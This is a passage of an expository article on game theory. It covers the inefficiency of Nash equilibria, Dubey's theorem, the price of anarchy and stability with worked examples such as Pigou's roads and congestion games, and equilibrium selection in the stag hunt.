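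Something similar happens when players choose from a continuous range. In Cournot's model of duopoly, two firms choose how much of the same product to make, and the total determines the price. Suppose the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, and production costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best reply has the same form, so in equilibrium both firms make 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

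If firm 2 keeps making 4 units, firm 1 can reach these points alone:

| Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 20 |
| 3.9 | 15.99 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4.1 | 15.99 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 12 |

The points lie on a curve that is vertical at its rightmost point, (16, 16). If firm 1 made 0.1 units less, its profit would fall by only 0.01 and firm 2's would rise by 0.4. If both firms did this, each would earn 16.38.

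Let Q be the firms' total output. Total profit is Q(12 − Q), which peaks at 36 when Q = 6. The firms share this profit in proportion to their outputs, so they can reach every division of 36, and the frontier is the line from (36, 0) to (0, 36). It passes through (18, 18), where each firm makes 3 units. But no profile on the frontier is an equilibrium. When total output is 6, a firm that makes q units does best by making 3 + q/2 instead, which is more than q unless the firm already makes all 6, and then the other firm gains by starting production. At (18, 18), for instance, a firm that raises its output to 4.5 earns 20.25 and leaves its rival with 13.5.

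### Dubey's theorem

Game theorists had long treated the prisoner's dilemma as typical in this respect. Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, set out to make that belief precise, and a journal published the paper in 1986. The theorem concerns games in which the utilities are smooth functions of the strategies, with continuous second derivatives. In nearly all such games:

- there are finitely many equilibria;
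- if an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, at least one player's strategy is at a vertex of the set of strategies open to that player.

The vertices are the two endpoints if a player chooses a number from an interval, and the pure strategies if a player chooses a mixed strategy. "Nearly all" means that the games for which the statements hold form an open and dense set. A game that satisfies the statements therefore still does after any small enough change in its utilities, and a game that violates them can be made to satisfy them by an arbitrarily small change.

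First-order conditions show where the result comes from. Let each of n players choose one number, and let aᵢⱼ be the rate at which player i's utility changes as player j's choice increases. At an equilibrium where every choice is strictly inside its range, nobody can gain from a small change of his or her own, so aᵢᵢ = 0 for every i. If the profile is also Pareto-optimal, there are non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the utilities' gradients is zero. With two players this leaves

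w₂a₂₁ = 0 and w₁a₁₂ = 0.

At least one weight is positive, so at least one of the two cross-effects must be zero, which means some player must be unaffected by a small change in what the other does. In the duopoly both cross-effects are −4, so the equilibrium cannot be Pareto-optimal.

With n players there are n equations, one for each choice, but only n − 1 unknowns, because only the ratios between the weights matter. The equations therefore have a solution only by coincidence, when the determinant of the table of aᵢⱼ is zero. A small nonstrategic change can make the determinant nonzero. For example, adding εx₂ to player 1's utility changes a₁₂ by ε without moving any equilibrium. Dubey completes the proof by using theorems from differential topology to show that the exceptional games are rare in the sense above.

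If a player's choice is at an endpoint, the equation for that choice becomes an inequality. There are then no more equations than unknowns, so an equilibrium can be efficient without a coincidence.

An example that Dubey credits to J. Rogawski shows all of this in a square. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1. Each player has an ideal point, and the player's utility is minus the squared distance from (x, y) to that point. Let player 1's ideal point be (0.2, 0.8) and player 2's (0.7, 0.3):

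u₁ = −(x − 0.2)² − (y − 0.8)² and u₂ = −(x − 0.7)² − (y − 0.3)².

Player 1 controls only x and does best with x = 0.2 whatever y is. Player 2 controls only y and likewise does best with y = 0.3 whatever x is. The equilibrium is therefore (0.2, 0.3). It gives each player −0.25, because the coordinate they control is at their preferred value and the other coordinate is 0.5 away from the value they prefer.

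The Pareto-optimal profiles form the straight segment between the two ideal points, on which x + y = 1. From any point off that line, moving at right angles towards it brings the pair (x, y) closer to both ideal points. From the equilibrium (0.2, 0.3), this move leads to (0.45, 0.55), where each player gets −0.125, half the loss at equilibrium. But player 1 would now like to move x back to 0.2, and player 2 would like to move y back to 0.3.

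If the ideal points share a coordinate, the equilibrium is efficient. For example, with ideal points (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.3), the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.3), which is player 2's ideal point. But if player 1's ideal x moves to 0.21, the equilibrium moves to (0.21, 0.3), which is no longer on the segment between the ideal points.

Efficient equilibria at the edge of the square are more robust to small changes in the ideal points. Let the ideal points be (0.2, 1.4) and (0.7, 1.2), both above the square. Player 1 then chooses x = 0.2, and player 2 chooses y = 1, the highest value allowed. No other point of the square is as close to player 1's ideal, so any change would harm player 1 and the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. If the ideal points move slightly, the equilibrium is still Pareto-optimal.

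In nearly all games, an equilibrium can be efficient only if it includes a strategy at a vertex, but such a strategy doesn't guarantee efficiency. If each firm in the duopoly can make at most 3 units, both produce at the limit and earn 18, which is an efficient equilibrium. If each can make at most 3.5, both still produce at the limit but earn only 17.5, less than if each made 3. The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is also inefficient, even though both players use pure strategies.

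### How often are pure equilibria efficient?

Dubey's theorem has almost no implications for the pure equilibria of finite games, because every player is then at a vertex of their mixed-strategy simplex. Cohen studied these games statistically in 1998 by filling their payoff tables with random numbers. *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) presents Cohen's formula for the probability that a pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal among the pure profiles.

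In these random games, every utility is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so we can take them to be uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose each of n players has m actions. A player's utility x at a pure equilibrium is the largest of m draws, which has density mxᵐ⁻¹. A profile that differs from the equilibrium in only one player's action cannot dominate it, because that player would be worse off. This leaves

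N = mⁿ − n(m − 1) − 1

profiles that could dominate it. Each of them does so with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ), independently of the rest. The probability that none does is therefore

[1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ)]ᴺ,

and averaging this over the players' equilibrium utilities gives the answer. With two players and two actions each, N = 1. The expected value of 1 − x is 1/3 for each player, so the only candidate dominates the equilibrium with probability 1/9. Other cases need more arithmetic:

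| Players | Actions each | Probability that a pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.801 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.720 |
| 2 | very many | 0.596 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.895 |

More actions make an efficient equilibrium less likely, since more profiles might dominate it. But Taylor reports that for any fixed number of players, the probability stays above 1/e, or about 0.37, no matter how many actions they have.

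As players are added to a random game, the probability that a pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal first falls slightly and then rises towards 1. Each new player with two actions doubles the number of profiles, but a profile that dominates the equilibrium must also leave that player at least as well off. The chance that a given profile does this for every player falls faster than the number of profiles grows, so an equilibrium is unlikely to be dominated when there are many players.

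We can infer little about welfare from this. In *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, Quattropani and Scarsini (2020) study the average utility per player in games with many players and two actions each. When utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average of about 0.67 at the pure equilibria and about 0.82 at the profile with the highest average.

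The probabilities in the table apply only to pure equilibria, and some random games have none. As Quattropani and Scarsini recount, a two-player random game with very many actions has a pure equilibrium with a probability of about 63%. They also depend on the utilities being independent, which they rarely are in the situations that games usually describe. Taylor shows how much this matters by looking at two extremes. In a zero-sum game every pure equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. In a two-player game where both players always receive the same utility, the probability is only

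(2m − 1)/m²,

which is 0.75 with two actions each and 0.19 with ten. It may seem odd that players with identical interests so often end up at an inefficient equilibrium. But only the largest number in the table is Pareto-optimal, while every number that is the largest in both its row and its column is an equilibrium. A table with ten rows and ten columns has about five such numbers on average.

### Games with an efficient equilibrium

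Some kinds of game always have at least one Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, including mixed ones, because no player can gain without another losing.

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* defines a game with common interests as one in which a single pair of utilities is better for both players than every other pair. The profile that gives this pair is an equilibrium, because no profile gives either player more. The stag hunt is such a game, and (Stag, Stag) gives the best pair. But the game also has an inefficient equilibrium in which both players hunt hares, so common interests guarantee that an efficient equilibrium exists but not that the players will reach it.

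The same reasoning covers games in which the players' interests are less closely aligned. Suppose some weighted sum of the players' utilities, with fixed positive weights, rises whenever a player gains by switching alone. A profile that maximises this sum is Pareto-optimal and also an equilibrium, because any profitable switch would raise the sum above its maximum. The prisoner's dilemma fails this condition with equal weights, because a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 but the sum falls from 6 to 5.

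Efficient equilibria can also occur when players' choices harm each other. *Pay or Play* (Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies games in which each player either accepts a fixed cost or takes a risk whose cost grows as more players take it. For example, getting vaccinated has a fixed cost, while staying unvaccinated is more dangerous when others are unvaccinated too.

If such a game has a pure equilibrium at which no player is indifferent between the two actions, then no other pure profile dominates it. Anyone who switched from playing to paying would be worse off, because the fixed cost is higher than what they bear now. So in a profile that harms nobody, everyone who plays at the equilibrium still plays. Anyone who joined them would also be worse off, because they would face at least as many others playing as at the equilibrium, where joining was already worse than paying.

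Not every pay-or-play game has a pure equilibrium. Oren and colleagues give an example with three players arranged in a circle, where each wants to play only if the previous one pays. But they prove that a well-known model of immunisation always has a Pareto-optimal pure equilibrium.

Suppose two people each decide whether to get vaccinated. Vaccination costs 3, and staying unvaccinated costs 2 if the other person is also unvaccinated and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, neither gets vaccinated and the total cost is 4. The total would fall to 3 if one of them did, but anyone who got vaccinated would be worse off than in equilibrium, so the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal among the pure profiles. It is no longer Pareto-optimal once they can randomise. If a shared coin flip decides which of them gets vaccinated, each has an expected cost of 1.5. Even if each independently gets vaccinated with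 probability 1/4, the expected cost is 1.875 each.

### Strong Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium rules out gains by one player acting alone and Pareto optimality rules out improvements for all the players together, but neither rules out gains by groups in between. Strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, requires that no group of any size can change strategies together and make every member better off while everyone else's strategies stay the same.

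In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. A strong equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because the condition covers single players, and weakly Pareto-optimal, because it covers the group of all players. Dubey uses a stricter version, which also rules out changes that help some members of a group and harm none, so a strong equilibrium in this sense is fully Pareto-optimal. In a two-player game, the only groups are the single players and the pair, so the strong equilibria in the stricter sense are exactly the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. The battle of the sexes has two of these, the stag hunt has one, (Stag, Stag), and the prisoner's dilemma has none.

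With three players, a Pareto-optimal equilibrium may not be a strong equilibrium. Suppose players 1 and 2 each have a button and player 3 has no choices. If both press, they gain 1 each and player 3 loses 3. If only one presses, that player loses 1 and the others get 0. If neither presses, everyone gets 0. This last profile is an equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal because the only profile that helps players 1 and 2 harms player 3. But it isn't strong, because players 1 and 2 can gain by pressing together. The strong equilibrium is for both to press, although the utilities then sum to −1.

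Dubey proved that in nearly all finite games, every player uses a pure strategy at a strong equilibrium in his sense. The reason is the same as for interior equilibria. If two players both mix, holding everyone else's strategy fixed leaves a two-player game in which the pair can almost always find a joint change that helps both.

Critics object that the definition assumes too much communication, since any group may plan a change in private and carry it out. The change need not be one its members would stick to. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players can improve on mutual defection by both cooperating, but each would then want to defect. A weaker concept, coalition-proof equilibrium, counts only joint changes from which no smaller group within the coalition would want to depart. Mutual defection is a coalition-proof equilibrium even though it is not Pareto-optimal.

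## Measuring how much welfare equilibrium play loses

Game theorists usually measure how far an equilibrium falls short of the best attainable outcome with two ratios. The price of anarchy, which Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is the largest attainable welfare divided by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. If players have costs instead of utilities, each ratio is the equilibrium's total cost divided by the lowest attainable total cost. Under these definitions, both ratios are at least 1, and a larger ratio means a larger loss. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, always put the equilibrium value in the numerator, so their ratios for utilities are the reciprocals of these.

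With the sum of utilities as the measure of welfare, the games from earlier sections give:

| Game | Largest sum | Sums at the equilibria | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 18 | 18, 15.75, 14 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes, pure equilibria only | 3 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes, all equilibria | 3 | 3, 3, 1.33 | 2.25 | 1 |
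| Cournot duopoly | 36 | 32 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The two rows for the battle of the sexes differ because the mixed equilibrium is much worse than the pure ones. Anyone measuring the welfare loss therefore has to state which equilibria they are counting, as well as which welfare function they are using.

The ratios can be read off the plane by drawing a line with slope −1 through the social optimum and another through each equilibrium. The line u₁ + u₂ = c is c/√2 from the origin, so the ratio of two lines' distances equals the ratio of their sums. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lines through (3, 3) and (1, 1) are about 4.24 and 1.41 from the origin. The gap between them is about 2.83, which is the absolute loss of 4 units divided by √2.

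### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from one town to another. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. There are so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects congestion.

The short road never takes more than an hour, so in equilibrium everyone uses it and everyone's journey takes an hour. If only a share x used it, the average time would be

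x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The equilibrium is unique, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1/(3/4) = 4/3.

A driver who joins the short road spends x hours on it and also slows down everyone already there, which adds another x hours to the total. Drivers compare only their own x hours with the hour the long road takes. The total is lowest when 2x = 1, but drivers keep joining until x = 1.

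Roughgarden and Tardos report that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network if each road's travel time has the form ax + b and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. The ratio can be much larger if travel times rise more steeply with traffic. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours, the average time is lowest, at about 0.28 hours, when about 79% of the traffic uses that road, and the ratio is 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

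### The smoothness argument

With finitely many drivers, each one has a noticeable effect on the others, and the ratio can exceed 4/3 even when travel times have the form ax + b. In the general model, called a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a short proof that the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most 5/2 when every resource costs each of its x users ax + b, with a and b nonnegative.

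Let s be an equilibrium, let s* be a profile with the lowest total cost, and let C be the total cost.

1. At the equilibrium, no player i can lower their own cost by switching alone to their part in s*. Adding this up over the players gives C(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ).
2. Take a resource with x users in s and y users in s*. A player who switches alone finds at most x + 1 users there, counting themselves. The resource belongs to y players' strategies in s*, so it contributes at most y(a(x + 1) + b) to the sum on the right.
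3. For all non-negative whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². It follows that y(a(x + 1) + b) ≤ (5/3)y(ay + b) + (1/3)x(ax + b).
4. The total cost of the resource is y(ay + b) in s* and x(ax + b) in s. Adding over all resources gives C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s), and therefore C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

The inequality in step 3 relies on x and y being whole numbers. When y = 1, it reduces to (x − 1)(x − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every whole number x but fails at x = 1.5. When y is 2 or more, the right side exceeds the left by at least (11/12)y² − y, which is positive. The case y = 0 is obvious.

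No smaller bound is possible. Suppose three drivers share six roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has users.

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁, h₁ | g₂, h₂, h₃ |
| 2 | g₂, h₂ | g₃, h₃, h₁ |
| 3 | g₃, h₃ | g₁, h₁, h₂ |

If all three take their short routes, each needs 2 minutes. If all take their long routes, each g road has one user and each h road has two, so each driver needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes. A driver who alone switched to their short route would share the g road with one other driver and the h road with two, and would still need 2 + 3 = 5 minutes. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 15/6 = 5/2. The short routes are an equilibrium too, so the price of stability is 1.

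The bad equilibrium is fragile because every driver is indifferent between the two routes. If the long route took even slightly more time, drivers would have a reason to leave it. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) studies this effect with a linear programme and finds that the worst-case bound often falls as the stability required of equilibria increases.

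The same proof works whenever some numbers λ > 0 and μ < 1 satisfy

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

for every pair of profiles s and s*. Roughgarden calls such a game (λ, μ)-smooth, and its price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). For utilities, the corresponding condition is that the sum of uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) is at least λ times the welfare at s* minus μ times the welfare at s. The bound is then (1 + μ)/λ. In one class of games, which includes firms choosing where to open facilities, both numbers are 1, so every equilibrium achieves at least half the largest welfare.

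Smoothness bounds also cover play that is not a pure equilibrium. Only step 1 assumes an equilibrium, and it considers just one deviation per player, which does not depend on what the others do. If s is random, step 1 still holds on average as long as no player could do better by committing to a fixed action in advance. The other steps hold for every s, so they also hold on average. The bound of 5/2 therefore applies to mixed equilibria. Even if the players never settle on an equilibrium, it also applies in the long run to repeated play in which each player learns to do about as well, on average, as the best fixed action would have done.

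### Games with no bound

No bound on the welfare loss holds for all games. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the welfare lost through mutual defection can be arbitrarily large. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a small improvement to a city causes the loss.

A population of size 1 can live in a red or a blue neighbourhood. Each is most pleasant when half the population lives there, and gets worse as it becomes crowded or empty. At first the neighbourhoods are identical, so people split evenly, everyone has a utility of 1, and the price of anarchy is 1. Now suppose living in the blue neighbourhood becomes better by a small amount 2δ, whatever its population. Some red residents move to gain the extra 2δ. The red neighbourhood gets worse as it empties, so more residents follow, until everyone lives in the crowded blue neighbourhood with a utility of only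 2δ.

An even split would now give a total of 1 + δ, so the price of anarchy is (1 + δ)/(2δ). For δ = 0.01 it is 50.5, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 0. Gairing and colleagues show that an equally small improvement to the red neighbourhood would bring back the even split.

### When the best and worst equilibria differ

A game can have a very high price of anarchy and still have an optimal equilibrium. In an example from Roughgarden and Tardos, k players each need a connection between the same two points. They can use a link that costs k or a link that costs slightly more than 1, and the users of a link share its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. This is an equilibrium with a total cost of k, because a player who switched alone would pay the whole cost of the cheap link, which is slightly more than 1. Everyone using the cheap link is also an equilibrium,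 with a total cost of slightly more than 1. The price of anarchy is therefore close to k, while the price of stability is 1.

Roughgarden and Tardos suggest using the price of stability when a designer can propose an outcome that the players are free to reject. The designer would propose the best equilibrium, so the ratio measures how much welfare is lost because the players can reject the proposal. In networks where k players share costs equally, the ratio can be as high as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.93 for ten players.

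Two equilibria can tie for best, as the two film outings do in the battle of the sexes. Nehzati (2026), in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria*, proves that such ties are exceptional in games with smooth utilities where players choose from ranges without endpoints. Suppose each of n players chooses one number. A pair of equilibria then has 2n unknowns. Each equilibrium must satisfy n first-order conditions, and a tie in total utility adds one more equation, for a total of 2n + 1. A system with more equations than unknowns normally has no solution.

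Nehzati adds small cubic polynomials to the utilities. At any two distinct profiles, these polynomials can change the utilities and their slopes independently, so almost every choice of them removes all ties. The best pure equilibrium, if there is one, is therefore typically unique. The same holds for any fixed weighted sum of utilities.

Symmetric games are an important exception. If two players have interchangeable roles and choose different numbers in an equilibrium, swapping the numbers gives another equilibrium with the same welfare. Most small changes to the utilities would break the tie, but they would also break the symmetry, which may be essential to the situation. The theorem also sets no minimum difference in welfare, so two equilibria may differ by a negligible amount.

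In a smooth game with several pure equilibria, then, the price of anarchy is typically larger than the price of stability. Their worst-case values over a whole class of games can still be equal. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) studies advertisers who bid in many auctions at once. Each advertiser picks a single number between 0 and 1, bids that fraction of its value in every auction and pays its bid for whatever it wins. Raising the number to win one more item also raises what the advertiser pays for every other item it wins, so an item may go to an advertiser who values it less.

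They prove that both measures equal e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Every pure equilibrium therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest possible welfare, and in some auctions even the best equilibrium achieves barely more than that.

This guarantee doesn't apply when there is no pure equilibrium, which can happen with only two bidders and two items. Suppose advertiser A values the items at 1 and 0.5, while B values only the second item, at 0.4. To keep B from winning the second item, A would have to bid at least 80% of its value for each item, and would gain at most 0.3. A could instead get the first item for nothing and gain 1. If B wins the second item, A does best to bid nothing. B then wants to cut its bid towards zero, which lets A take the item back cheaply. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists in these auctions is NP-complete.

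### What the ratios depend on

The price of anarchy of the prisoner's dilemma is 6/2 = 3. Adding 10 to every utility changes no one's incentives, but the ratio becomes 26/22, or about 1.18. Subtracting 1 from every utility makes the ratio infinite, because the utilities at the equilibrium then sum to zero. In the drawing, these changes slide all the points along the diagonal. The gap between the two welfare lines stays the same, but their distances from the origin change. A ratio of sums is therefore meaningful only if the zero point of the utility scale is meaningful.

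The same problem arises with travel times. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, consider a stretch of road that every driver must use before choosing a route. If that stretch takes an hour in Pigou's example, the ratio falls from 4/3 to 2/1.75, or about 1.14, although the choice between the two roads is the same. They propose measuring how much time each driver saves compared with the longest journey they would accept. The result is then the same whether or not the model includes the shared stretch, provided the limit includes it too, but it depends on the limit. If drivers in Pigou's original example would accept up to two hours, the ratio is 1.25/1 = 1.25, and if they would accept three, it is 2.25/2 = 1.125.

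The price of anarchy also depends on the units of utility, because the sum of utilities does. Tripling player 1's utilities in the prisoner's dilemma raises it from 3 to 15/4. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, avoid this dependence by replacing the sum with the Nash product of the players' gains over a baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the ratio is 9/1 = 9 before the tripling and 27/3 = 9 after it. But the ratio still depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is what each player can guarantee alone, which is 1 in the original game, neither player gains anything at the equilibrium and the ratio is infinite.

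Roughgarden and Tardos recommend using ratios when costs have a concrete meaning, such as money or delay. When utilities only express preferences, they consider it more appropriate to just say that another outcome is better for everyone.

The ratios also don't show who bears the loss. The price of anarchy is 4/3 both in Pigou's example and in the vaccination example from the previous section, where the total cost is 4 in equilibrium and 3 at the optimum. Moving to the optimum in Pigou's example halves the journey time of half the drivers and leaves the others no worse off, but in the vaccination example it makes the person who gets vaccinated worse off.

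### Finding the best equilibrium

Calculating the price of stability requires finding the best equilibrium. This is easy if only pure equilibria count and the game's table is small enough to check every cell. Mixed equilibria are much harder to find. A common method for two players is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability and then solve a linear problem for the probabilities. With 20 actions each, there are about 1.1 trillion possible guesses.

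Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a given utility, so no method for deciding this is likely to be fast in every case. Conitzer and Sandholm (2008), in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, extended this to the sum of utilities and showed that even a rough approximation is hard to find.

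Their proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players use a fallback action and each gets a small utility ε. Its only other equilibria, one for each way of making the formula true, give each player n − 1. So the best equilibrium has a total utility of 2(n − 1) if the formula can be true and only 2ε if it cannot. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, an algorithm that always found an equilibrium with at least a millionth of the best total would reveal whether the formula can be true. Deciding this is NP-complete, so no such algorithm can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

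The largest sum of payoffs in the game is 2(n − 1) whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so the price of anarchy is always (n − 1)/ε. The price of stability is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and (n − 1)/ε if it is not. A Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether a two-player game has one is also NP-complete.

The problem becomes much easier if the players can act on private recommendations from a mediator. A correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a correlated strategy under which each player, told only his or her own part, wants to follow it. Let p(s) be the probability of pure profile s. The correlated equilibrium with the largest sum of utilities is the solution of this problem:

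maximise Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ uᵢ(s)

subject to

Σ p(s)[uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every pair of i's actions a and b, where the sum covers the profiles in which i plays a,

and the requirement that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The inequalities mean that a player who is told to play a cannot gain by playing b instead. Everything is linear in p, so this is a linear programme. With two players and 20 actions each, it has 400 unknown probabilities and 760 of these inequalities, which a computer can handle easily.

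Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the programme bounds both ratios. Dividing the social optimum by the largest sum at a correlated equilibrium gives a lower bound on the price of stability, and dividing it by the smallest gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy. In the battle of the sexes, the smallest sum at a correlated equilibrium is 4/3, the same as at the mixed Nash equilibrium, so the upper bound of 2.25 equals the price of anarchy. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, and both bounds are 3.

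The programme is practical only if one can list all the pure profiles. With 30 drivers and two roads, there are already more than a billion. A short description of the roads and their travel times would define the same game, but for many kinds of games with such compact descriptions, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard too.

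## Judging a Pareto-optimal profile as a prediction and as an outcome

Even when a profile is both Pareto-optimal and an equilibrium, as (Stag, Stag) is in the stag hunt, the players may not choose it, and it may not be a good outcome. Whether they choose it depends mostly on what they expect each other to do, while whether it is good depends on how the utilities are distributed and who else is affected.

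### How sure a stag hunter has to be

(Stag, Stag) gives both hunters 9, more than any other profile gives either of them. But suppose a hunter believes that the other will go for the stag with probability p. Going for the stag then pays 9p on average, and going for hares pays 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. The stag is at least as good only if

9p ≥ 7 + p, or p ≥ 7/8.

A hunter who thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will hunt hares expects a payoff of 7.2 from hunting the stag and 7.8 from hunting hares, so he should hunt hares. Each hunter also knows that the other is making the same calculation. Even if both want the stag, they may end up hunting hares because each suspects that the other has doubts.

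John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations in their 1988 theory of how players choose between equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In a game with two players and two actions each, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger there than at the other equilibrium. A hunter who leaves (Stag, Stag) loses 1, and one who leaves (Hare, Hare) loses 7. The products are 1 and 49, so (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant, although (Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Here that is hare, which has an expected payoff of 7.5, against 4.5 for stag.

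Changing a player's utility by an amount that depends only on the other player's action can change which equilibrium is payoff-dominant, but not which is risk-dominant. If we subtract 3 from each hunter's utility whenever the other goes for the stag, (Stag, Stag) gives 6 each and (Hare, Hare) still gives 7 each, so (Hare, Hare) becomes payoff-dominant. The losses from deviating are still 1 and 7, so the threshold of 7/8 and the risk-dominant equilibrium stay the same. We therefore can't infer from the Pareto comparison between the two equilibria how confident a player must be to play their part in either one.

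Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory predicts that rational hunters will go for the stag. Harsanyi later changed his mind because of an argument by Robert Aumann. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes him as writing in 1995 that he would now use only risk dominance.

### Aumann's argument about promises

If the hunters talk beforehand and agree to hunt the stag, neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as the other keeps it. Aumann nevertheless argued in 1990 that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

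A hunter who is going for the stag gets 9 if the other hunter does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who is going for hares gets 8 if the other goes for the stag and 7 otherwise. Both kinds of hunter want the other to go for the stag, so both would promise to go for it themselves. The other hunter can't tell from the promise which kind is speaking, and has no more reason to go for the stag than before.

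The argument depends on the difference between the payoffs of 8 and 7. If hunting hares yielded 7 whatever the other hunter did, a hare hunter would gain nothing by making a false promise. In the battle of the sexes, a false announcement would lower the speaker's own payoff. If player 1 says she will see film A and player 2 believes her, she gets 2 by going to film A and 0 by going to film B.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before picking a message. But a speaker who has yet to choose, and who expects the listener to believe the promise, gets 9 by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin call such a message self-committing. In 1996 they accepted the logic of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would often get the hunters to hunt the stag anyway.

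Charness points out that both positions are consistent. If listeners ignore promises, making one changes nothing, and if they believe promises, speakers have a reason to keep them. A slight dislike of lying could decide between the two. Charness bases this suggestion on a model by Sjaak Hurkens, in which a tiny cost attached to messages is enough for a single speaker to get their preferred equilibrium.

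### Why rare mistakes favour the risk-dominant equilibrium

Players may also reach an equilibrium by copying what works, without reasoning about each other. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes a large population in which people meet in random pairs and the action that currently earns more becomes more common. In our stag hunt, both equilibria are stable under this process. If more than 7/8 of the population hunts the stag at the start, stag hunting spreads to everyone, and if fewer do, it dies out.

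In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, added rare mistakes to models of this kind. Suppose each of ten hunters chooses the best reply to what the whole group did in the previous round, but makes a mistake with a probability of 1%. If everyone is hunting the stag, two simultaneous mistakes leave only 80% doing so, which is below 7/8, so everyone wants to hunt hares in the next round. If everyone is hunting hares, at least nine hunters must mistakenly hunt the stag in the same round before everyone wants to hunt it in the next.

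Two or more mistakes happen about once in 230 rounds, and nine or more about once in 10¹⁷ rounds. The group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares, wherever it started. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at the risk-dominant equilibrium approaches 100%, whether or not it is also payoff-dominant, because leaving it takes more mistakes than leaving the other equilibrium.

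These models can take a very long time to reach their long-run outcome. With 100 hunters, it takes 13 simultaneous mistakes to end the stag hunt. At a 1% error rate, that happens about once in 32 billion rounds, so a large population that starts by hunting the stag will in practice keep doing so. The wait is shorter in Young's model because people respond to a small sample of past encounters, and a few mistakes can make up most of what someone sees.

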